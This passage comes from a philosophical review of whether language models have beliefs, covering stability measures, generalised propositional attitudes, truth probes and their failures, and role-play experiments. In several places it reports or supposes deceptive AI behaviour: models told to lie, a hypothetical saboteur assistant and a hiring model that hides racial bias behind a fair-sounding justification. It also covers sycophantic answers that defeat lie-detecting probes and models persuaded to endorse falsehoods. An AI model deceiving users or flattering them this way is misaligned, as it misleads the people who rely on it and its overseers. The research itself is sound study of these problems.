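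"Paris is in France" should be an easy case, and there is evidence that facts of this kind are firmer than others. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, point out that two claims can look equally strong on their own but differ in how secure they are. Suppose a model gives the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The claim that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile, because the Sweden claim counts against it.

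They measure this by taking every other claim x in the test set that the model doesn't reject, and estimating how probable P is for the model given x. The stability of P is the share of these claims that leave P above the threshold for belief, t:

γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) ÷ (number of claims x).

A score of 1 means that nothing else the model accepts or leaves open would dislodge P. Across 12 models, the typical average score was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for which drugs treat which conditions. Dies and colleagues got their probabilities from probes on the models' internal activity, whereas belief* doesn't depend on anything internal. But they also challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among claims that started with equal probability, the less stable ones shifted more in 83.3% of the combinations of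 model and subject, so the score is some evidence about behaviour. The largest of these models had 72 billion weights, and the best commercial models may behave differently.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, came closest to testing the Paris case directly, and Schwitzgebel cites their work as a caveat to his verdict on that case. In their test, a user claimed that Barcelona, not Madrid, was the capital of Spain. When the model disagreed, the user spent up to twenty turns trying to change its mind. They also tested four other claims, including that the Earth is flat and that 2 + 2 = 5. The user appealed to friendship, raised general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, and exploited the model's earlier concessions, but never offered evidence about Spain or the Earth. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly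 suspended judgement.

All eight models in the first round in October 2025 gave way on every claim, usually within three to eight turns. Some accepted that Barcelona was the capital after agreeing that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. This argument often failed on the eight successors that Sokol and colleagues tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. But they also gave way on some claims, typically after a philosophical argument. They first conceded that their confidence was only a product of statistics in their training data, then agreed that this cast doubt on ordinary facts, and finally withdrew the fact in question.

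This looks bad for belief*, because a general doubt about how language models know things is not new evidence about where the Spanish government sits. But there are reasons not to make too much of it. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so in any run, so their results don't show how often it happened. They also didn't try the same conversations on people. And a model that writes "The Earth is flat" to a user who has begged it to might be humouring the user. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical replies, but accept that a model could play along without saying so.

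For almost any practical purpose, it therefore seems fair to say that a current chatbot believes* that Paris is the capital of France. A tourist can rely on this ascription, but it may not be good enough for someone building a system that determined strangers will try to mislead.

### From belief to generalised belief

Thormann starts from the generalised propositional attitudes that Chalmers proposes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Chalmers introduces them because "belief" and "desire" are vague everyday words.

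Generalised attitudes could be broader than beliefs in two ways. The attitude itself might be broader, such as having a model of how things are, and its object might be broader than the kind of claim a sentence expresses. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings isn't much like a sentence, but it can be accurate or inaccurate, and Chalmers would count it. He also stipulates that generalised attitudes don't require a mind, so researchers can use the concept without first settling whether AI systems have minds. He leaves open the exact conditions for having a generalised attitude, and says defining them will take some work.

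Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a 2026 paper that is still in progress, does some of this work in order to define deception by AI systems. He wants states that are easy enough to have that nobody need fight over ascribing them to machines, yet substantial enough to explain what a machine does. He calls them g-beliefs and g-desires and defines them together. Write B(p) for the state of g-believing p, and D(q) for the state of g-desiring q. These states are g-beliefs and g-desires if and only if they meet two conditions:

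1. B(p) and D(q) together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true.
2. For any such pair, there are sufficiently different claims p′ and q′ such that the system could instead be in B(p′) with D(q), or in B(p) with D(q′), and each of these new pairs has the function of causing different behaviour from the original pair.

The first condition is close to the belief-desire-action principle that the colleague relied on to explain the failed Linux script. The second requires that either state can change while the other stays the same. For example, Ana takes an umbrella because she expects rain and wants to stay dry. She would leave it at home if she expected sunshine and still wanted to stay dry, or if she expected rain but wanted to get wet.

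### What a state is for

Thormann uses "function" to mean the effect a state was designed to have, or the effect that caused training, learning or some other selection process to keep it. A smoke alarm's function is to detect fires, even when burnt toast sets it off.

This is why a g-belief can be false. Suppose a thermostat hangs in direct sunlight and registers 26 degrees when the room is at 18, so the heating stays off. The thermostat is still in the state its designers built to stand for 26 degrees, so it falsely g-believes that the room is at 26. If the state's content depended only on what triggers it, the state would stand for "the room is at 26 or the sun is on the sensor", and the thermostat would never be wrong.

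A system can have g-beliefs that are false across a whole subject, as long as the attitude was reliable enough elsewhere for selection to favour it. G-desires can also misfire, causing behaviour that makes the desired outcome less likely. Thormann also suggests that false g-beliefs could sometimes be useful. For example, a chatbot trained to satisfy its users might acquire the g-belief that each user's ideas are genius.

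The chatbot example is less convincing than the thermostat. Praise pleases users whether or not their ideas are good, so a state that training kept because it produced praise doesn't obviously have the function of guiding behaviour that succeeds if the ideas are genius. It might be simpler to say that the chatbot g-desires to please the user and correctly g-believes that praise will do so. Thormann could reply that the state belongs to a general kind that tracks the truth well on other subjects, and that it gets its function from that kind. To decide between these descriptions, researchers would need to know how the state arose in training and what else it does.

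Whether a system has g-beliefs depends partly on its history, whereas Schwitzgebel says that how a believer came about makes no difference unless it affects the believer's dispositions. If someone set a network's weights at random and they happened to match those of a working chatbot, the two systems would behave in exactly the same way. On Schwitzgebel's definition, they would have the same beliefs*. But nothing selected or designed the random network's states, so they would have no function in Thormann's sense, and the network would have no g-beliefs. This is awkward if the term is meant to predict behaviour, but the problem rarely arises in practice because people design or train every AI system that anyone uses.

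### A table, a warning call and a thermostat

Thormann tests the definition on very simple cases, beginning with a table. The function of its four legs is to keep it steady so that people can sit at it. One might jokingly say that the table g-believes that four legs are stable and g-desires that people sit there. If any effect on the world counts as behaviour, the table may even meet the first condition, since its state does bring people to it if four legs are stable. It fails the second condition because a table that g-believed the same thing but g-desired that people stay away would have to behave differently, such as by shedding a leg, and no state of a table would make it do that.

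An animal's warning call is a more serious candidate. The call indicates that a predator is near and makes the animals that hear it run. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls a signal that both describes the world and directs behaviour a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. If the call always produces the same flight, no animal can take in the information that a predator is near and do something else with it, such as leading the predator away from its young. In that case the call fails the second condition, and the flight is no evidence that the animal g-believes anything.

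Thormann only supposes that the call works in this fixed way, and he suspects that many animals have g-beliefs. If an animal's response to a call varies with what the animal wants, that is evidence of g-beliefs.

A thermostat with an adjustable target qualifies, though it can g-believe and g-desire only claims of the form "the temperature is x". Its registered temperature and its target can each change without the other, and each change can alter what it does. If the room is at 18 degrees and the target is 21, it turns the heating on. It turns the heating off if the room warms to 23, or if someone instead lowers the target to 16. It was also designed to work this way, so that the room reaches the target if the reading is correct.

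A thermostat needs a dial to meet the second condition. If its target were fixed at the factory, it would turn the heating on and off just as reliably, but it could only ever g-desire one thing. With a dial, the temperature reading alone no longer determines what the device will do, and this is roughly what distinguishes a belief from a reflex.

Thormann accepts that g-beliefs can exist in things that nobody would credit with beliefs. He notes that interpretationists who go by behaviour may object that the mechanism explains a thermostat better than talk of attitudes does, as one can also object about ELIZA. He replies that someone who didn't know what was inside might still have good reason to use talk of attitudes.

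### Does a chatbot have g-beliefs?

The definition is about internal states, so Thormann looks at what researchers have found inside language models. Probes can often tell from a model's activity whether a statement it is processing is true. Such states would be a natural result of training, since tracking truth helps to predict text. But training might instead have favoured states that track something that usually accompanies truth, such as what is socially acceptable to say. Those states would have a different function and wouldn't be g-beliefs about the facts.

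The second condition requires these states to combine with changeable goals. Thormann describes an experiment in which Yang and colleagues gave models true and false statements and told them to answer honestly or to lie. Each combination of instruction and truth value produced a distinguishable pattern of activity. Replacing a lying model's activity in the last layers with that of an honest model made the lying model answer honestly. This suggests that a model may represent what is true separately from what to do about it, as the definition requires. But Thormann considers it unclear whether the truth-tracking states guide what the model writes.

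More recent work reduces that doubt. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered models' activity along the directions that their probes associated with truth, which reliably changed the models' later behaviour. These states therefore affect behaviour, but it doesn't follow that they exist because of those effects, or that they combine with a range of different goals the way a thermostat's reading combines with its target.

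For those who find this definition too demanding, Thormann allows an interpretationist version, on which a system has g-beliefs if ascribing attitudes with these functions best explains what researchers observe about it. A chatbot would qualify more easily on that version, but the version would lose much of what distinguishes g-belief from quasi-belief.

### Three terms, three cases

It helps to apply all three terms to the same things: a thermostat with a dial, a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps a map of the apartment, and a chatbot that reliably answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

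| | Quasi-belief | Belief* | G-belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, about the temperature | Yes on a loose interpretation scheme, no on a strict one | No | Yes |
| Robot vacuum, about the layout of the apartment | Yes | Doubtful, and depends on the purpose | Yes, if it can pursue different goals with the same map |
| Chatbot, about Paris | Yes | Yes, for most purposes | Probably, but this depends on its internal states |

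The terms don't form a scale from weakest to strongest. G-belief is hardest to establish for the chatbot and easiest for the thermostat, because people know what the thermostat's designers intended and can see how its parts work. Belief* is the other way round, because it requires a rich and varied pattern of behaviour, which the chatbot has and the thermostat lacks. The thermostat registers 18 degrees and turns on the heating, but it does nothing else with the information, such as telling someone or inferring whether the window is open.

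Whether the vacuum cleaner has g-beliefs depends on how it uses its map. If it uses the same map to reach the kitchen when it has to clean there and its charging dock when the battery is low, and if a change in the map changes its route to the same place, then the map and the goal can vary independently, as the definition requires. An older model that turns whenever it bumps into something is more like the warning call, because the bump both signals an obstacle and makes the machine turn, and the machine can't use the signal for anything else.

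For belief*, the vacuum cleaner can be compared with the nurse's assistant robot. Schwitzgebel expects that a robot which found the pills gone would do more than go to the wrong drawer. It would remark that the pills were supposed to be there, start a search, or at least not offer the patient an empty hand. A vacuum cleaner that finds the sofa gone will probably just clean the space and update its map, which is a thinner pattern of behaviour. Still, he is happy to say that a delivery robot believes* that a pavement is closed, and a vacuum cleaner's behaviour isn't much thinner than that. Someone who only wants to know why the machine keeps avoiding an empty patch of floor could reasonably say that it believes* there is a sofa there.

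All three terms probably apply to the chatbot, but different findings would count against applying each one. Congdon observes that if he steers a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs invert at once, and he thinks this limits how useful the term is. The definition of quasi-belief allows for the change, since a different interpretation now fits the behaviour. Belief* allows for it less easily, because an instruction isn't evidence, and a system whose answers about Paris reversed for good after one instruction wouldn't have the required stability. If the chatbot goes back to saying "Paris" when the role-play ends, it is more like an actor, and Schwitzgebel doesn't count a performance against what a person believes.

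A system could behave perfectly and still lack g-beliefs. The system that looks up every reply in an impossibly large table would answer every question about Paris just as the chatbot does, and stick to its answers just as firmly when challenged, so it would have the same quasi-beliefs and the same beliefs*. But because each reply is stored whole, the system has no separate state for the capital of France that could combine with different goals to produce different replies. On Thormann's main version of the definition, it therefore has no g-beliefs about Paris.

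## When does a state inside the network count as belief-like?

Neither quasi-belief nor belief* depends on whether a chatbot looks up whole replies or has a separate state for each fact, because behaviour can't reveal which it does. Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers should look inside the network anyway, because a language model is hard to question but easy to inspect. An economist can find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. Nobody can pay a language model, and it might not care about money if they could. But researchers can read every number the network computes, change any of them, and rerun the same conversation from the same starting point, which no psychologist can do with a person.

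Part of this case has weakened since 2024. Models then did little except write text, whereas coding agents now carry out long tasks, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* recovered a fairly steady degree of belief from capable models' answers alone. But some behaviour still fits more than one explanation. The mistaken assistant and the saboteur could each have written the failed Linux script, and internal states might help to decide between them. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job applicants, which could reject someone because of her race and still write a fair-sounding justification.

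### How to build a truth probe

A network turns each token of a sentence into a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. The list for a given token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If the network works out whether a sentence is true, the result should therefore show up in the list for the last token. A truth probe takes that list and estimates whether the sentence is true. Researchers build one in four steps:

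1. Collect statements that people can label with confidence, half of them true and half false. For one of their probes, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 statements about which country a city is in.
2. Feed each statement to the model and record the list for its last token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, this list has 4,096 numbers.
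3. Set about 30% of the statements aside. On the rest, adjust the probe until its estimates fit the labels as well as possible.
4. Test the probe on the statements set aside, and then on other subjects and other kinds of sentence.

The probe that Poulis and colleagues trained is about as simple as a probe can be:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)).

h is the list for the statement, μ is the average list across the training statements, and w holds one adjustable weight for each of the 4,096 numbers. The probe subtracts μ from h, multiplies each resulting number by its weight and adds up the products. The function σ then turns the total into a probability. If we picture each statement as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, w is an arrow through that space, and the further a statement lies along the arrow, the higher its estimated probability of being true. Researchers call the arrow a truth direction.

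A probe takes the network's activations as input, not the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using one to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. The comparison is easy to overstate because researchers train the probe to match their own labels. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can predict the market very well by reversing his uncle's tips. His predictions depend entirely on the tips, but his uncle doesn't share them and goes on buying the wrong shares. Similarly, a successful probe is evidence that a network's activations contain information about which statements are true, but much weaker evidence that the network treats those statements as true.

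### Why two early probes failed

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early probing methods and found that both failed in basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell developed the first, which used labelled statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for Meta's LLaMA 30b. When they trained probes on the other subjects and tested them on scientific facts, accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer.

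They then negated the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is below chance. When they trained new probes with the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies added to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts still only reached 53% to 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in plain affirmative sentences but not in sentences containing "not".

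Burns and colleagues had developed the other method, which needs no labels. It takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trains the probe to give one of them a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. If p⁺ is the probe's estimate for the plain statement and p⁻ its estimate for the negation, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

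Burns and colleagues trained a probe to minimize a quantity with two parts. The first part is small when the probabilities the probe gives a claim and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second part stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. They reported accuracy above 80% on a number of models. On LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann got between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score, even though their probes had made the quantity very small. At the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones an average of 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the formula almost perfectly but doesn't track truth, because only about half of the plain statements were true.

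More varied training sentences would probably fix the problem with "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper one would remain. Researchers can train and test probes only on statements they can label, and among those, truth correlates with many other properties, such as being common knowledge, being easy to check online or appearing in textbooks. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would still do well on the test. The difference would matter only for disputed claims, such as whether a higher minimum wage causes unemployment, which are the ones where people would most like to know what a model thinks.

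### The four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing criteria for when a representation counts as belief-like, since scoring well on a test is not enough. Their criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

A representation is accurate if the answers read from it are mostly true on subjects the model should know. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on lies could have beliefs that are reasonable but false. They chose truth because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why a model succeeds at its tasks. Interpreters of an unknown language similarly start by assuming that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before turning to harder ones, such as monetary policy.

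Coherence means that the readings are consistent with one another. If a model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup". A method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and".

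Uniformity requires the same method of reading the network's internal states to work across topics. A direction that separates true from false statements about numbers, but not about cities, isn't uniform. This criterion matters most for disputed claims, since researchers can read off a model's view of the minimum wage only if the method works beyond the topics they trained it on.

The last criterion, use, is that the model should tend to rely on the representation as it would on a belief when working out what to write. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and ask again. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. In other cases it is harder to say how the output should change, because an honest model and a deceptive one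 would both benefit from accurate beliefs but would write different things.

A representation can meet some of these criteria and fail others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a single probe on many kinds of true and false statements at once. In Llama-3.3-70B, the main direction they found was accurate and fairly uniform, with an accuracy of 0.85 on logical claims and higher on every other kind. They then tested use by shifting a smaller Llama model's activations along various truth directions and comparing the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions that worked for only one subject raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

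These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues note that their general direction mixed factual truth with flattery of the user, and the questions didn't test for flattery. But they also suggest that a probe may be able to assemble a general truth direction from narrower ones when only the narrower ones affect the model's answers. In that case, the general direction would be useful to measure but a poor candidate for a belief.

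### Why belief-likeness comes in degrees

Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for any of the criteria, partly because people are inconsistent too. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about belief*. Dies and colleagues found that the probabilities they extracted from language models were rarely exactly coherent. They argue that a formal theory is still useful when a model roughly fits it, and that researchers can then study how the model departs from it.

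Herrmann and Levinstein's other reason is practical. They want to know when it helps an interpreter to treat a representation as a belief, and the better a representation meets the criteria, the more it helps. A direction that fails on one unusual sentence in fifty is still useful to the interpreter. They also say that if no representation in a model came close to meeting the criteria, calling any of its states beliefs would be much less helpful.

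One consequence is that a model may come to count as more belief-like without changing. A network may have no single truth direction, but there may be a rule for finding the direction for each kind of sentence. Once researchers learned that rule, they would have one method that worked across subjects, and the model's representation would count as uniform. This is odd if belief-likeness is a fact about the model, since we don't usually think a person's beliefs depend on the quality of the available brain scanners. It makes more sense if "belief-like" describes how successfully an interpreter can treat the state as a belief.

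### How well do newer models do?

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* tests all four criteria together. The "heads" are attention heads, units within each layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The experimenters trained probes on single heads as well as on the main stream of activations that runs through the network. Large models did well on accuracy, and also on use, because altering the activations changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Uniformity depended on the probes' training data, and probes trained on varied statements found truth directions that agreed across subjects. The results were most encouraging for single heads. The paper concludes that the models can have propositional attitudes on some standard theories, including a minimal functionalism on which a state counts as a belief if it plays roughly the right role.

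Poulis and colleagues help explain why earlier results on coherence were so uneven. They measured how often a probe scores a true statement higher than a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every pair is ranked the wrong way round. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on sentences of that kind from layer 4 onwards, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated sentences. Middle-layer probes trained on the same sentences did well on both kinds. It seems that the early layers mostly represent whether a sentence contains a negation, and that later layers compute whether the sentence is true.

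This can't fully explain the 2023 failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. But their model was older, and their statements were more varied than a list of cities.

Uniformity has clearer limits. Poulis and colleagues' probes worked for simple facts but broke down when the model had to keep count. On statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a probe trained directly on such statements scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction they found was almost unrelated to the one for the bare sentence.

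Some of these failures may be weak evidence about belief. The four models had between 2 and 9 billion weights, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the harder questions when asked. A small model that can't do a three-step sum has no true belief about the result for a probe to find. The accuracy criterion applies only to subjects on which the model should know the answer.

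A probe can fail to transfer even when a general representation exists. Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others. The probes scored only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user, which is a serious problem for using them as lie detectors. But a probe trained on all of these kinds together did well on each of them, so there was a general direction that the narrower training had missed.

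### Are probes too fragile?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that results of this kind can't establish that a model has beliefs, however good probes become at separating true statements from false ones. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A hiker who thinks a frozen lake would probably hold her weight may still treat the ice as too thin and walk round it. She accepts that the ice is too thin without believing it. If she had a dog to rescue, she might walk straight across, because what she accepts depends on what is at stake, while her belief about the ice should change only with the evidence.

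Acceptances guide action, are coherent to some degree and occur on every subject, so a representation could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria and still be an acceptance rather than a belief. Friedman and Duede say that telling the two apart requires varying the evidence and the stakes and observing what the system does. They compare using a probe to studying an ostrich feather, which would never reveal that birds fly.

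One worry is that what researchers find in a network depends on the concepts they use to search it. The Othello probes gave very different results when researchers classified the squares as black and white than when they classified them as belonging to the player and the opponent. Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect what experts widely believe.

The most serious problem for Herrmann and Levinstein's view comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). The paper shows that a model can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. Shifting activations along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points. Representations of general knowledge mostly stayed the same, and the changes affected claims that the conversation was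 about, which would include "this machine runs Linux." Some of these changes might be ordinary learning, since a user can supply new information. But if the same shift has different effects early and late in a conversation, the direction may no longer represent the same thing. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief-like representation has to be over time.

But researchers can run probes repeatedly while varying the circumstances, just as Friedman and Duede want them to vary the circumstances when they watch behaviour. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did something close to this by having models play 15 characters from the past, such as Darwin. For each character, they collected 120 false claims that the character would have accepted. One was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They then scored the claims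 with a truth probe, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

They induced the characters in several ways. The lightest of the training methods used 300 sample answers in character, and a deeper one, called Open Character Training, also trained the model on descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, they took a model with emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow set of harmful examples had made it malicious more generally, and tested it mainly on harmful falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities. They also challenged each model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked questions whose answers depended on the false claim. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were:

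| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on sample answers played its parts convincingly and identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but its truth scores hardly moved. A probe can therefore help to separate what a model says in a role from what it represents as true, which is close to the distinction between acceptance and belief. The models in the other two rows behaved similarly but had different probe results, so the probe picks up a difference that these behavioural tests miss. This comparison is rough, because the models were defending different kinds of claim.

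The study also lends some support to Friedman and Duede. The behavioural tests alone would have shown that the lightest training was shallow. The false historical claims scored 0.43 after that training, which implies a score of about 0.38 before it. That is well above the score of an average falsehood. Old books assert these claims, so the probe may partly measure how often people have written something. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might track how likely a statement is to appear.

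Friedman and Duede accept that internal work is worth doing and deny only that it is the largest part of the account. The use criterion already includes a behavioural test, since researchers can only see whether a representation affects anything by watching what the model writes. The two sides still disagree over whether internal or behavioural evidence should come first. Friedman and Duede seem right that a probe result from a single setting is poor evidence of belief. But behaviour alone isn't necessarily better evidence, since the mistaken assistant and the saboteur are hard to tell apart that way.

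### What "belief-like" adds to "quasi-belief"

Suppose researchers want to know whether the coding assistant has a belief-like representation that the programmer's machine runs Linux. They could add "The user's machine runs Linux" to the conversation and apply a truth probe to that sentence. If the score was high, they could push the corresponding activations towards falsehood and ask for another script. A switch to Windows commands would be evidence that the assistant had been using the representation. They would also have to check that the method gave sensible results for "The user's machine doesn't run Linux" and for claims about other things.

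The colleague who said that the assistant quasi-believes the machine runs Linux didn't have to do any of this, because her claim was only about its behaviour. Calling its state belief-like means claiming that something in the network encodes whether the statement is true, that this encoding is consistent with the network's encodings of other statements and works across subjects, and that what the assistant writes depends on it. The enormous table of stored replies would have the quasi-belief without the belief-like state.

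A failed search for the belief-like state wouldn't prove the colleague wrong, because most probes look for a single direction at a single layer, and a network could represent a fact across many places. Even if researchers somehow established that no such state existed, the assistant would be just as predictable.

A model can also seem to quasi-believe a claim without having a belief-like state for it. Someone who saw only the replies of the model playing Darwin would say that it quasi-believes in the aether, but its truth score for the aether suggests that it represents the claim as false. The conflict shrinks once the interpreter takes into account that the lightly trained model usually abandoned such claims when challenged.

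Calling a state "belief-like" implies nothing about consciousness, so someone who thinks belief requires feeling can accept every probe result and still refuse to call the state a belief. The criteria for a belief-like state are stricter than those for a g-belief. The thermostat with a dial has a g-belief about the temperature, but its reading covers only one subject, so it can't be tested for uniformity across subjects.

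## Could a model's states be borderline beliefs or a kind of their own?

Herrmann and Levinstein allow a state to be more or less belief-like without asking whether it is a belief. Some philosophers who do ask say that models partly believe things, as people sometimes do. Others suspect that a model's states are unlike anything in human psychology, in which case it would also be wrong to call them partly beliefs.

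### Neither believing nor failing to believe

The idea of in-between believing was first applied to people. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, imagines Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years in school. If asked, she will readily agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she has also met words such as "anarquista", which is masculine when the anarchist is a man, and she uses them correctly. She would take back the rule if one of these words came to mind, but usually none does.

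Someone could fairly say that Ellen believes the rule when wondering which side she would take in an argument about grammar, but that she doesn't when wondering whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. Schwitzgebel's other example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticises a friend whose daughter takes drugs, and sincerely denies that her own son uses them. But when he comes home late at night with bloodshot eyes, she sees through his denials.

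Geraldine is confident in both moods, but about opposite things, so she isn't simply unsure. Someone who is 60% sure that it will rain, by contrast, will hedge whenever the subject comes up. Schwitzgebel also denies that there is a hidden fact about what Geraldine believes while she is busy at work and not thinking about her son. In his view, once we know what she would do, think and feel in each situation, there is nothing more to find out about what she believes.

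Some failures to act on a belief don't count against having it. Joe knows there is beer in his fridge but tells a thirsty guest he has none because he doesn't want to share it. Schwitzgebel excuses such lapses because Joe would act like a believer again as soon as the guest left. A chatbot that says the Earth is flat because a user asked for a story is likewise excused, but one that confidently gives opposite answers to two wordings of the same question is not. The second chatbot is more like Geraldine than like someone who is unsure.

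On Schwitzgebel's view, a system with no conscious experiences is at best an in-between case of belief, however closely its behavior matches a believer's. No single disposition is essential to a belief, so Joe might still believe there was beer in the fridge even if he would feel no surprise at finding it gone. But a system without experiences has no dispositions to feel anything, whatever the claim, and no change in its circumstances would produce the feelings, so their absence can't be excused as Joe's lack of surprise can.

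Calling a chatbot a "borderline" believer is ambiguous. If it is borderline because it lacks certain experiences, it is borderline about everything, and the label doesn't help a user decide which answers to rely on. If it is borderline because it behaves inconsistently, it may be a borderline believer about the periodic table and a full believer about Paris.

Many philosophers deny that belief requires experience. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which are programs built around a language model that store information as ordinary sentences. It concludes that a wide range of theories allow these agents to have beliefs and desires. They satisfy even Fodor's theory, it finds, because their language of thought is English. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that psychologists routinely discuss unconscious attitudes, motivations and biases. Schwitzgebel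 could reply that the people who have these attitudes are conscious, and that he already counts some unconscious beliefs as in-between cases. But he also says that he has no strong objection to defending a purely behavioural account of belief on practical grounds, so he doesn't insist on the part of his theory that makes the models' states borderline.

### Minimal cognitive agents

Shevlin proposes that language models may be minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps few other mental states. He reaches this proposal by criticising the view that a chatbot merely plays a role. When an actor plays an angry man, the audience knows that nobody is angry but can still make sense of the character, because an actor with real intentions is producing the performance. If a language model has no mental states, it is unclear why treating it as a character should predict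 its behaviour so well.

On one view, a model stitches together fragments of human writing. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. He thinks the comparison suits models without posttraining, which drift from one voice to another, but suits current assistants much less well, because they keep a fairly steady character, look things up, take in new information and cooperate with other programs.

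He singles out beliefs, desires and intentions because he considers them "shallow" states, which we ascribe on the basis of stable patterns in behaviour. Emotions and bodily sensations are "deeper" because they depend more on how a system works inside. So a chatbot's claim to have a headache deserves much less credit than its apparent belief about Paris.

Some philosophers think belief is deep too. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, which Shevlin discusses, beliefs form automatically, put people in an unpleasant state when evidence contradicts them, and tend to grow stronger if left alone. Shevlin thinks language models are unlikely to meet these conditions, but that this matters only if the aim is to explain human belief. Vertebrates detect light with one type of cell, and insects and molluscs with a quite different type. A theory of vertebrate vision has to mention the vertebrate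 cells, but a theory that covers all animals has to be more general. A theory of belief in intelligent systems might similarly cover both people and language models.

Such a theory might also cover chess computers, which many people would consider absurd. Shevlin answers that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, whereas a language model's cover almost everything people can put into words, and the model can combine them to reach new conclusions. He admits that some differences from human belief remain. What a model learns from a user often disappears when the conversation ends, and people feel anguish at giving up a cherished conviction.

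He suggests treating belief as a position on many scales to accommodate these differences. He takes the idea from the philosopher Andy Egan, who described delusions such as Capgras as halfway between belief and imagination. The scales might include how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it takes part in inference and how much emotion it carries. A person's belief about where she left her glasses responds quickly to evidence and carries little emotion, while a religious conviction may be the opposite. A chatbot's state about Paris would score high on inference and, unless chatbots have feelings, zero on emotion.

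This is a good way to describe models, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that they have genuine beliefs. To defend that claim, Shevlin would need to say which scales matter and how far along them a state must be to count as genuine, and he doesn't. Schwitzgebel could accept all these scores and still call the model an in-between believer.

### Many beliefs and one desire

Shevlin wants to distinguish language models from chess computers, but Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, thinks the two have a great deal in common. Frankish deliberately adopts Dennett's theory, the one most favourable to models, and still concludes that they have only one basic desire and perform only one type of intentional action (an action done for a reason).

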